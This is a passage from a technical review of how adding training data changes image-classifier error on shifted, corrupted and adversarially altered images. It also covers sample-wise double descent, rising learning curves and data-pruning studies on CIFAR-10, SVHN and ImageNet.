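Accuracy on CINIC-10 as a whole lies almost perfectly on a line, yet the 1,000 images mentioned earlier, on which better networks do worse, come from this dataset. Kaplun and colleagues call this set CIFAR-10-Neg. To remove images with doubtful labels, they kept only those that a large pretrained network, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, classified correctly. They then trained several ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, computed the accuracy profile of each remaining CINIC-10 test image, and kept the 100 images in each class whose profiles fell the most.

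As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg fell by about 20 points. Some fall was guaranteed for ResNet-18, because Kaplun and colleagues chose images on which its accuracy fell. DenseNet-121, a different design not used in the selection, showed the same fall, which is stronger evidence. For networks pretrained on other images, accuracy rose on both sets together.

The set shows that such images exist but not how common they are, because it holds only the most extreme cases. Kaplun and colleagues also varied training time here, so the result is not a learning curve.

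As with the long tail, an average can hide a small set like this. If accuracy falls by 20 points on 5% of the shifted images and rises by 20 points on the rest, the average still rises by 18 points. Subsets don't always behave differently, though. Kaplun and colleagues found a line when they looked only at the dogs in ImageNetV2.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that estimate a classifier's accuracy on shifted images without using their labels. These methods failed on datasets whose groups come from a strong but misleading link between the label and some other attribute, as when most water birds appear on water. They did not fail when the benchmark split PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, by object category. The average rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.79 for each of the seven categories. Misleading links seem to be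 a better warning sign that these methods will fail than small groups are.

### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

The line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on shifted images can even slope downward. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. They coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label, and mislabelled some of the training images. The networks trained until they fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The shifted test images had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks with higher ordinary accuracy did better on the shifted images when few training labels were wrong, but worse when many were.

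Sanyal and colleagues saw the same reversal in more than 400 networks trained on satellite photographs, after linking the label to the region of the world and adding label noise with a probability of 0.5. The relationship was positive without the noise, and positive but weaker when the networks did not fit all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early. So the misleading link reversed the relationship only when the networks also memorised the noise.

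One proposed explanation starts from a classifier with one useful feature and many *nuisance features*, which have nothing to do with the label. The useful feature can't account for a wrong label in the training data, so the classifier fits that label by giving small weights to nuisance features. On ordinary test images, the effects of these weights mostly cancel out. If a shift moves many nuisance features in directions that push the classifier toward the wrong answer, the effects add up and can change its prediction.

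More data then makes the problem worse, because a larger training set with the same share of wrong labels contains more of them to memorise. In a simulation with 300 features, only one of them useful, accuracy on ordinary data rose with training set size whether or not some labels were wrong. Accuracy on shifted data rose if all the labels were correct and fell if some were wrong. The simulation used a linear classifier and artificial data. The image experiments compared networks but did not test the effect of training set size, and they had far more label noise than a carefully labelled dataset. It is still unknown whether a small convolutional network trained on real photographs would get worse with more data for this reason.

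### Coverage matters more than count

The subset experiments suggest that more images from the same source don't raise effective robustness. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) tested what does. They used an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture, to make images that look like CIFAR-10's. For the training set, they drew the random numbers from one half of a high-dimensional sphere. For the shifted test sets, they rotated that half by increasing angles, so it overlapped less and less with the training half. The test images looked almost the same to a person, but accuracy fell steadily as the angle grew.

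They then trained a ResNet-20 in three ways:

| Training images | Accuracy as the shift grows |
|---|---|
| standard number, from half the sphere | falls |
| twice as many, from the same half | falls by practically the same amount |
| from the whole sphere | does not fall |

The last result partly follows from the experiment's design, since a network trained on the whole sphere has training images from every region in the test sets and so faces no shift. The experiment still clearly shows that adding images from a region already covered is a poor substitute for covering the missing region. But it tested only one doubling, at a size where an ordinary learning curve is already fairly flat, so it can't rule out a small benefit from much larger increases.

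Data augmentation also helped, possibly because altered copies of the training images cover a wider range of images. Accuracy still dropped by around 10% on the shifted images. Across the networks tested, the drop grew roughly in proportion to the average distance between a shifted image and its nearest training image.

### How uncertainty on corrupted images changes with data

A classifier that fails on a shifted image does less harm if it signals that it is unsure. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertainty changes with the size of the training set. They compared the predictions of several versions of a network on the same image and split the total uncertainty into two parts. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is how unsure the versions are on average. *Epistemic uncertainty* is the rest, which measures how much the versions disagree.

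For example, suppose one version gives "cat" a probability of 90% and "dog" 10%, while another gives the reverse. Their average is 50% for each, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each version alone has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. More data should reduce this part, because versions trained on more images tend to disagree less.

Rosso and colleagues trained ResNets on growing subsets of CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, averaging over every type and strength of corruption. To get several versions of one network, they left dropout on during testing, so each pass used a different random part of the network. Uncertainty on the corrupted images followed a power law in the number of training images, as it did on ordinary ones. In classical statistics, epistemic uncertainty shrinks as 1/n for simple models, but the exponents here varied with the network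 and the training method.

The main experiments on ordinary CIFAR images used only four training set sizes, from 25% to 100% of the data, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a fourfold range. More data did not always reduce disagreement. With one training method, which steers the network towards solutions that change little when its weights do, epistemic uncertainty rose as the training set grew.

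Lower uncertainty on corrupted images is useful only if error falls with it. The standard ResNet-34 that Yi and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10 misclassified about 75% of images with strong impulse noise (random black and white pixels). If extra data made several versions of such a network agree more without making them more accurate, their uncertainty would flag fewer of their mistakes. Checking for this would require plotting error and uncertainty on the same corrupted images at each training set size.

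## Does more data close the gap on adversarially altered images?

Adversarial examples are harder for a classifier than shifted images because an attacker chooses the changes to fool that classifier. *Robust accuracy* is one minus the robust error defined earlier. For CIFAR-10, the usual limit ε on the size of the changes is 8/255, so each of an image's 3,072 colour values can change by up to 8 on a 0 to 255 scale.

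Testers can't try every alteration within that limit, so they run a standard set of automated searches called AutoAttack and count the images for which none of them finds a mistake. This count gives an upper bound on the network's robustness, since a better search might find more mistakes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a CIFAR-10 network that scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a search adapted to its design.

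The main defence is *adversarial training*. For each batch, the algorithm looks for the permitted alteration of each image that raises the network's loss the most. It then takes an ordinary gradient step on the altered images with their correct labels. Each step therefore takes about nine times as much computation, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

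Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a Wide ResNet on adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images. It correctly classified almost all the altered training images but only 47% of the altered test images, compared with about 87% of the unaltered test images. On MNIST, accuracy on altered images was around 90%, with little difference between training and test images. The gap between training and test images on CIFAR-10 led them to ask whether robustness simply takes more data.

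### Two clouds of points

They answered the question exactly for a very simple kind of data. An "image" is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1. Each class is a round cloud of points:

x = yθ + noise

The unknown vector θ is the centre of the +1 class, and its entries are about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ, which is at most a small constant times d^(1/4).

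A simple learner flips the sign of every training image labelled −1, then averages all the training images to get an estimate w of θ. It classifies a new image x by the sign of w·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. One training image is enough for an error of 1% or less, however large d is. θ contributes about d to the sum, while the noise contributes about σ²√d, which also grows in proportion to d.

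An adversary can shift every number in the image by ε in the most harmful direction. This changes the sum by ε times the total of the absolute values of the entries of w. Noise in w doesn't cancel in that total because the signs are ignored. With one training image, the total is roughly 0.8σd, which grows faster than d because σ also grows with d, so the attack succeeds once d is large. Averaging n images divides the noise in w by √n, and the learner becomes robust when n reaches about ε²σ², or a constant times ε²√d.

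Here is an example with 10,000 numbers per image, σ = 6 and ε = 0.25:

| Training images | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 72% |
| 3 | under 0.001% | 10% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d images, the robust error stays close to 50%, the error rate of random guessing. For a fixed ε, robust accuracy therefore takes about √d times as many images as ordinary accuracy, ignoring the logarithmic factor. Two later papers, discussed below, quote the requirement as d, but the theorem for this model gives √d. The value of √d is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet photographs at 224×224 pixels. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so these figures aren't predictions for real networks.

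In the proof, the adversary erases whatever the training set has revealed about θ. After n images, the best estimate of θ has entries of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)). If n is small compared with σ², even the largest entry is below ε, so the adversary can subtract the whole estimate from every +1 image and add it to every −1 image. Given the training set, the altered images of both classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier gets half of them wrong on average.

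The argument assumes no prior knowledge of θ. A convolutional network has some knowledge of images built in, such as the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building in more knowledge of this kind could reduce the amount of data needed. Real images may also be less noisy than those in the model.

The number of extra training images needed for robustness depends heavily on the type of data. In a second model, every number in an image is +1 or −1, with some flipped at random. Linear classifiers again need many more images to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 undoes any alteration smaller than 1 and becomes robust after a single training image. MNIST is close to this case because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white.

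### Robust learning curves on real images

Schmidt and colleagues then trained networks on class-balanced, nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 images of house numbers. They measured accuracy at several values of ε. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, the only dataset large enough for the curves to flatten, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

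An added layer that approximates rounding greatly reduced the number of images the MNIST network needed. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, as the theory predicts for images with many shades.

The result reported at each size is the best over several network sizes and training values of ε, so every point looks a little too good. The test also used only one kind of search, which is weaker than AutoAttack. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the difference between the ordinary and robust curves.

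### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and more data doesn't always remove this cost. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, studied the difference in ordinary test loss between a robust classifier and a standard one trained on the same n images. They used the two-cloud model, with a distance μ from each centre to the midpoint along every feature and noise σ. If ε is smaller than μ, the gap widens as long as

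n < max{1.5, 2 ln(1/(1 − ε/μ))} × (σ/μ)²

It shrinks towards zero once n reaches

n ≥ (K + 2 ln(1/(1 − ε/μ))) × (σ/μ)²

where K is a constant whose value they don't give. With σ/μ = 10, the gap widens up to at least 150 images if ε is half of μ, 460 if it is 90% of μ, and 921 if it is 99%. If ε is larger than μ, the gap widens forever, towards a fixed limit.

This happens because the robust classifier should only use features whose training average is larger than ε, since an adversary can cancel the rest. With very few images, the averages are so noisy that most exceed ε by chance, and the two classifiers nearly agree. With more images, the averages settle near μ and some fall below ε, so the robust classifier drops features that the standard one uses correctly. With even more images, the averages stay above ε, but only if μ is above ε.

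More data can increase the robust classifier's ordinary loss. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) describes three cases in the same model. Against a weak adversary, the loss falls steadily as data is added. Against a medium one, with ε a little below μ, it falls, rises and falls again. Against a strong one, with ε above μ, it may fall briefly but then keeps rising.

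The medium case appears to rest on a mistake. Both papers use a formula that gives a feature full weight in the wrong direction if its average is positive but below ε. Zero weight gives a lower loss under attack, so the formula doesn't describe the best robust classifier. With zero weights, the gap in Chen and colleagues' result is half as large at every n, and their thresholds stay the same. The strong case remains, but the medium case disappears. When ε is below μ, more data always makes a feature's average more likely to exceed ε, so the ordinary loss can only fall.

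Min and colleagues also simulated a one-feature classifier scored by its error rate. For ε between 0.7 and 1.0 times μ, the error rose and then fell as the training data grew. In simulations with a support vector machine, which looks for the widest margin between classes, more data raised the ordinary loss at ε = 0.7, even though the signal was larger, at 1.

They also proved, for a toy problem, that ordinary error can rise with more training data. At each of N positions there is one positive point at height μ and one negative point at height −μ, so a boundary at height 0 classifies every point correctly. If an adversary can move points by a distance ε larger than 2μ, it can push a positive point below the negative one. The robust classifier must then drop its boundary below both points, which misclassifies the negative one. Each new position in the training set adds another misclassified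 point, so ordinary error rises as images are added.

All of these results need strong assumptions. The theorems of Chen and colleagues, and the three cases of Min and colleagues, use a linear loss, which keeps falling as the margin of a correct answer widens. That loss can get worse without any more mistakes. Performance on the toy problem is measured by mistakes, but the result needs an adversary who can turn one class into the other. Neither paper includes experiments on images, and on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 the ordinary accuracy of robust networks has gone up with more data.

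### Adding unlabelled and generated images

In 2019, Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10, with labels guessed by a network trained on the labelled ones. A copy of the leaderboard on Nicholas Carlini's website lists their network at 59.53% robust accuracy and 89.69% ordinary accuracy.

Most later gains came from *diffusion models*, a type of image generator. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compare several such results. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images, and in 2025 Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, used 50 million with a large vision transformer. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack:

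| Generated images | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust error ÷ ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Wide ResNet, 34 layers | 84.6% | 55.3% | 2.9 |
| 1 million | Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 91.4% | 64.0% | 4.2 |
| 20 million | Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 92.4% | 67.3% | 4.3 |
| 50 million | Wide ResNet, 70 layers | 93.3% | 70.7% | 4.3 |
| 300 million | Wide ResNet, 94 layers | 93.7% | 73.7% | 4.2 |
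| 50 million | large vision transformer | 95.8% | 75.0% | 5.9 |

From the first row to the last, the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy narrowed from 29 percentage points to 21, but the ratio of robust to ordinary error doubled. Robust error fell from 36.0% to 26.3% as the number of generated images rose from 1 million to 300 million. This corresponds to an exponent of about −0.06, so the curve is far flatter than the ordinary curves on CIFAR-10. The networks also grew over this range, so more data alone would probably have reduced the error even less.

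Wu and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained the same smaller transformer for the same number of epochs and changed only the share of generated images in the mix. These robust accuracies come from a single search, so they run slightly higher than AutoAttack's:

| Share of generated images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
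| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Ordinary accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, as it did with the weak adversary. The network did almost as well without any real photographs as with the best mix.

The generator in this experiment learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so its pictures add no new photographs. Robust accuracy still rose from 47% to over 70%, so the dataset must have held far more useful information than the 2018 methods extracted. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of the 2018 result, that CIFAR-10 is too small for robust training, because Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to any algorithm that starts from the same n images, including one that first trains a generator on them. The generated images probably help mostly by keeping the network from memorising how to resist alterations of 50,000 particular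 pictures.

The generator can also help through its internal representations. When Huang and colleagues trained the classifier to match them, robust accuracy rose from 55.3% to 57.7% with no generated images, and from 71.3% to 72.0% for a mid-sized transformer with 50 million generated images.

### A ceiling near 90%

To see where the curve ends, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted

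loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. It is the extended power law with an extra term for network size. They also let B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. Even with unlimited data of perfect quality, the fit levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used.

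The team then examined the 2,629 altered test images that fooled that network. Three team members and the AI model GPT-4 labelled them. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the altered test set is 90.46%. By the team's criteria, 727 of the images no longer showed their original class. Some had become unclear, and others convincingly showed something else, which is the situation that Min and colleagues' toy problem assumes. Without those 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate rises to 96.46%.

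These spoiled images are good evidence that the ceiling is below 100%, but its exact value is much less certain. The human figure comes from three people who all worked on the project, and the images were altered to fool one network, so another network would produce a different set. The fitted figure relies on extrapolating about a billionfold in computation, and even a fourfold extrapolation in data can be unreliable for ordinary learning curves.

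## When does more training data make a classifier worse?

Some learning curves show error rising as training images are added. One cause is a bad batch of new images, such as the skin-lesion photographs whose coloured patches misled a network. But error can also rise when the new images come from the same source as the old ones and have equally good labels. This can happen even when error is averaged over many random training sets, so an unlucky draw is not always the cause.

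Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, distinguish two kinds of learning curve in which error rises as training data is added. In a *peaking* curve, error rises for a while and then falls again. In a *dipping* curve, error reaches its minimum at a finite training set size, then rises and never returns to that minimum, even with unlimited data.

### A network that can only just fit its training set

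Peaks in test error appear near the limit of what a network can memorise. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, call this limit the *effective model complexity*, the largest number of training images on which a given training procedure reaches near-zero training error. Training for longer raises the limit. Wrong labels and data augmentation lower it, because they make the training set harder to fit.

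A network with one hidden layer of 15 units has about 12,000 weights. Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, found that 15 units is roughly the smallest width that can fit 4,000 MNIST digits. With 500 digits, many different settings of the weights would fit the training set, and training tends to find one that also works on new digits. With 4,000, effectively only one setting fits, and fitting a few odd or mislabelled digits can distort the network's predictions on ordinary ones. With 40,000, the network can't fit every digit, so a few wrong labels have little influence.

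If this distortion is strong enough, the learning curve falls, rises to a peak at the limit and falls again, which is called *sample-wise double descent*. A network wide enough to fit a whole dataset never reaches its limit on that dataset, so its curve has no such peak.

### The mechanism in linear regression

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, works through a simple case. Each example x is a list of d random numbers, and its label is x·β plus noise with standard deviation σ. The model has to learn the d weights in β. If there are fewer examples than weights (n < d), gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit every label exactly. The average squared error, beyond the noise that no model can predict, is then about

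(1 − n/d) × |β|² + σ² × n/(d − n)

The first term is the part of β in directions that no training example covers yet. The second comes from fitting noise in the labels and is a form of *variance*, meaning that the learned weights change a lot from one training set to another. When n is larger than d, only the second term remains, and the error is about σ² × d/(n − d).

The table uses Nakkiran's values of d = 1,000, σ = 0.1 and |β| = 1. The last column adds a penalty on large weights, the linear counterpart of weight decay, set to the best strength for each row. Its values come from the standard formula for large d.

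| Training examples | Uncovered directions | Fitted noise | Total error | Total with tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without the penalty, error rises fivefold between 900 and 990 training examples. At 990, the model is no better than one that always predicts zero, and its error doesn't return to its 900-example level until about 1,050 examples.

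Late examples make the model worse because little in each one is new. The 991st example has a squared length of about 1,000, but only about 10 of that lies in directions that earlier examples don't cover. The model has to use this small uncovered part to match the new label exactly, including its noise. That takes large weights, which cause large errors on new examples. At 500 examples, the uncovered part is about 500, so small weights are enough.

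Less noise makes the harmful stretch shorter. With σ = 0.01, error starts to rise only at 990 examples, and with no noise it never rises. The tuned penalty removes the peak, and Loog and Viering cite a proof of this for data that varies equally in all directions. But Loog and Viering also describe regression problems where error rises for reasons unrelated to the model's capacity, and where regularisation can make the rise worse.

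The range where more data makes the classifier worse is also easy to miss. Measuring this model at only 400, 800 and 1,600 training examples would produce a smoothly falling curve.

### Convolutional networks on CIFAR

Nakkiran and colleagues found the same peak on real images with a two-layer network whose first layer kept its random starting weights. When that layer had 1,000 units, test error on small images of clothing peaked at about 1,000 training images.

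The effect was weaker in convolutional networks. The experiments used five-layer networks of many widths, trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 in which 10% or 20% of the training images had wrong labels. At some widths, doubling the number of training images did not reduce test error, and at some widths neither did quadrupling it from a starting size of at most 12,500. Much narrower and much wider networks benefited from the extra data.

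The plateau comes from two effects that cancel out. More images lower the error at most widths, but they also move the peak in error towards wider networks, so a network that was past the peak can end up at it. In these experiments, more data raised the error only for text, where some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.

Most of the evidence on label noise comes from changing the width of the network while keeping the number of images fixed. A learning curve crosses the same region of high error by changing the number of images instead, so these results show when that region exists but not how much the error would rise along a learning curve.

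| Source | Network | Training images | No added noise | 10% or 20% label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran and colleagues | five-layer | CIFAR-10 | no peak | peak |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | plateau | peak |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | peak | peak |
| Gu and colleagues | fully connected | 4,000 from MNIST | no peak | peak |
| Gu and colleagues | five-layer | CIFAR-10 | peak | higher peak |

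The two groups got different results for five-layer networks on CIFAR-10 without added noise. Gu and colleagues trained for 200 epochs (about 78,000 gradient steps), while Nakkiran and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps. Gu and colleagues suggest that label errors already in CIFAR-10 caused the peak they saw. Nakkiran and colleagues think wrong labels are just one thing that can make a task hard for a network to fit. The peak on CIFAR-100 is compatible with both explanations, because that dataset has more wrong labels and fewer images per class.

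Standard practices such as early stopping and tuning weight decay remove most of the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues found no case in which more data hurt if they stopped training at the best moment, although finding that moment exactly requires the test labels. A fixed weight decay did not remove the peak in test error over network width. Tuning the weight decay can flatten the peak in both linear models and neural networks, though the proof covers only linear models.

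Recent work also suggests that the peak is uncommon in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the peak generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of vision transformers and offers early stopping as a possible reason. In *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026), networks with 2 to 10,000 hidden units showed no peak on MNIST at any training set size, and larger training sets gave lower error.

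### How often learning curves rise

Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) built *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves for 32 kinds of classifier on 265 datasets. Training set sizes grow by only about 9% per step, and each point is the average of 25 runs. They counted a rise in error only if it passed a strict statistical test.

On the 72 most carefully selected datasets, error rose somewhere on 9.9% of the curves, and 11.5% of the curves bent the wrong way, with error falling slowly at first and faster later. At least one of these faults appeared in 14.9% of the curves. A curve can bend the wrong way without more data doing harm, as with the flat start that Hestness and colleagues saw on ImageNet. Peaks made up 5.0% of all curves and dips 6.1%. Because the test can give up to 5% false alarms, the figure for peaks alone is weak evidence.

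A few methods produced most of the badly behaved curves. On the full set of datasets, the share of such curves was 1.5% for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, 27.9% for a simple neural network, and 37.7% for linear discriminant analysis, a classical linear classifier. The curves for linear discriminant analysis peaked when the number of examples was close to the number of input features, as in Nakkiran's model. Rescaling the input features fixed most of the neural network's problems. Some of the network's peaks came from an interaction between batch size and training set size, which could also happen in image experiments that use the same batch size for every training set size.

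These results are only indirect evidence about image classifiers, because the database consists mostly of tables of measurements and none of the 32 methods is a convolutional network. Yan and colleagues also used default settings throughout, so they could not tell how many of the rises would remain after tuning.

### Detectors that got worse until someone retuned them

In an older example from computer vision, tuning determined whether more training data made the results worse. Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (*Do We Need More Training Data?*, 2015) studied object detectors, which find and mark objects in photographs. Their detectors slid templates of edge patterns across the image. For 11 kinds of object, the researchers collected 81,075 training examples, compared with 6,167 in the standard dataset.

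Zhu and colleagues found that a face detector with a single template got worse when they trained it on more faces. Its training objective balances the total penalty for badly classified examples against a penalty on large weights. Adding faces increases the first penalty, so a balance that suited a small training set allows overfitting on a large one. When they chose the balance again for each training set size, more data improved the detector.

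Even after tuning, a template trained only on frontal faces beat one trained on the full set, which also included side views. On the same training images, the template trained on all the faces had the lower training loss but made 900 mistakes, while the frontal one made 470. The loss grows without limit as an example moves further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary, so a few unusual faces can pull the template away from the shape that most faces share. This matches Loog and Viering's conditions for dipping: a model too simple to represent the right answer and a training loss that differs from the error rate.

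With several templates per object, performance levelled off at about 10 templates and 100 training examples per template because the templates were limited, not the data. On faces, the templates reached an average precision (a standard detection score) of 76% with 900 training examples, while a model built from movable parts reached 91% with fewer than 200. Convolutional networks learn their own features, so the 100-example figure probably doesn't apply to them.

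### Which images would a rising curve affect?

When atypical images are only a small share of the test set, average error can rise clearly only if error on typical images rises. A rise on atypical images alone may not be visible in the average.

Jiang and colleagues found individual images on which accuracy fell with more training data, but no published study seems to have measured sample-wise double descent separately for typical and atypical images. The peaks and plateaus reported on CIFAR are all averages over test images.

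Indirect evidence suggests that the peak mostly affects images that networks usually get right. Nakkiran and colleagues trained groups of five ResNet-18s, giving each network its own random 15% of wrong labels, and took the most common answer in each group. This vote reduced error most near the peak. Voting corrects mistakes that only a minority of the networks make, so it would do little for images that nearly every network gets wrong.

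Robust error is the error on adversarial examples, one kind of atypical image, measured separately. ResNet-18s trained adversarially on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images had a prominent peak in robust error as their width changed, even with no label noise.

For each training image with a wrong label, Gu and colleagues found the correctly labelled images with the most similar internal representations and checked whether most of these belonged to the mislabelled image's true class. On MNIST, this was true for nearly 100% of the mislabelled digits in wide networks, compared with about 70% near the peak in test error. The wide networks had memorised the wrong labels but represented nearly all the mislabelled digits close to correctly labelled examples of their true class, which would protect similar test images from the wrong labels. This explanation doesn't cover ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, where the share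 fell to zero at the peak and stayed at zero although test error came down again.

More training data may be more likely to reduce accuracy on atypical images beyond the peak, where average error is falling again. A network of fixed size then has more training images than it can memorise. If the long-tail theory is right, the rare images it no longer memorises were helping it classify rare test images. But more data also brings more examples of each rare kind, so error on rare test images could rise or fall.

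To guard against error rising with more training data, Loog and Viering describe keeping the old classifier unless the new one does significantly better on held-out images. Since most held-out images are typical, this rule could reject a classifier that improves only on rare images.

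## Which extra training images help most on atypical inputs?

More images from the same source can leave test error flat or even raise it, so it matters which images a researcher adds. Choosing a small training set, say a few thousand images, from a larger pool is called *data pruning* or *coreset selection*. Most methods give every image a difficulty score, like those described earlier, and keep the hardest ones. With only a few thousand images, this usually makes the classifier much worse overall, even though training on hard images might seem likely to help with atypical test images, which are also hard.

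### A student learning from a teacher

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, worked out when hard examples are worth keeping. They studied the *perceptron*, a classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the sum. A "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights T labels random inputs x:

y = sign(T·x)

A "student" perceptron sees only the labelled examples and has to find weights close to T. To score difficulty, the researchers train another student briefly as a probe. If its weights are J, the *margin* of an example is

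m = y × (J·x)

An easy example has a large margin, meaning it lies far on the correct side of the probe's boundary. The method keeps the fraction f of the pool with the smallest margins and trains a new student on only those examples.

With randomly chosen examples, the student's error follows a power law with an exponent of −1. If the pool is large compared with the number of weights, keeping the hardest examples gives a much lower error than keeping a random set of the same size. If the pool is small, keeping the hardest examples is worse than keeping random ones, and keeping the easiest is better.

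Easy examples give a rough estimate of the boundary's direction. Hard examples are nearly perpendicular to the teacher's weight vector, so a few of them provide little information about its direction, but a large number determine it almost exactly.

Keeping a fixed fraction of the pool gives only a temporary advantage, because error falls exponentially at first and then returns to a power law with exponent −1. If the fraction kept shrinks as the pool grows, error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. A good student learns almost nothing from a random example, which it would already classify correctly, but it still learns from examples near the boundary.

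Keeping only the hardest examples also requires an accurate difficulty score. If the probe's weights point 10° away from the teacher's, then with a very large pool, keeping fewer than 24% of the examples doesn't help. At 20°, the limit is 46%. This is because the examples that the probe scores as hard cluster around its own boundary, which differs from the teacher's.

In the theory, whether data is plentiful depends on the number of examples per weight, a measure that doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the full CIFAR-10 training set provides only about 0.005 images per weight. That would be extremely scarce data for a perceptron, yet hard images help ResNet-18 at that dataset size. The theory explains why the best choice of images changes as data grows, but it can't be used to predict how many images that takes.

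### Did error fall faster than a power law?

Sorscher and colleagues tested these predictions with ResNets on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet, varying the size of the pool and the fraction they kept. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN they scored difficulty with *EL2N*, which measures how far a network's predicted probabilities are from the correct answer early in training, averaged over ten networks. For ImageNet they used memorisation scores.

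On CIFAR-10, the best strategy switched from easy to hard images as the pool grew, as in the theory. On all three datasets, the lowest error at each training set size fell faster than a power law. The clearest case is SVHN, where 300 more networks were trained to trace the curve, and an exponential fitted it much better than a power law did. When the probe was trained for only 4 epochs instead of 40, the advantage faded and the curve became a power law, as the theory predicts for an inaccurate score. The effect on ImageNet was weaker with scores other than memorisation.

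However, these curves count only the images kept for training. EL2N and memorisation scores need a label for every image in the pool, so they save training time but no labelling. Sorscher and colleagues also built a score that needs no labels. It groups images by their representations in a network trained without labels, and images are hard if they are far from the nearest group's centre. Choosing 80% of ImageNet with this score gave 90.5% top-5 accuracy, compared with 89.9% for a random 80% and 90.8% for the full dataset. At 60%, the advantage over random choice was only 0.3 points, within the noise between runs.

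One learning curve can be both steeper and higher than another. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Spanning Training Progress*, trained ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-10 chosen in several ways. One method, "Forgetting", keeps the images that the network most often learned and then got wrong again during training.

| Images kept | Error, random choice | Error, EL2N | Error, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
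| 5,000 | 16.2% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| 10,000 | 11.1% | 31.4% | 23.8% |
| 15,000 | 9.4% | 13.3% | 10.9% |
| 25,000 | 6.6% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 35,000 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 4.6% |

Between 5,000 and 25,000 images, the average exponent is about −1.6 for EL2N and −0.56 for random choice. EL2N's curve is steep mostly because EL2N does so badly at the start. It crosses the random curve between 15,000 and 25,000 images. On CIFAR-100, forgetting did better than random choice with 35,000 images but worse with 25,000.

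### Hard images in small training sets

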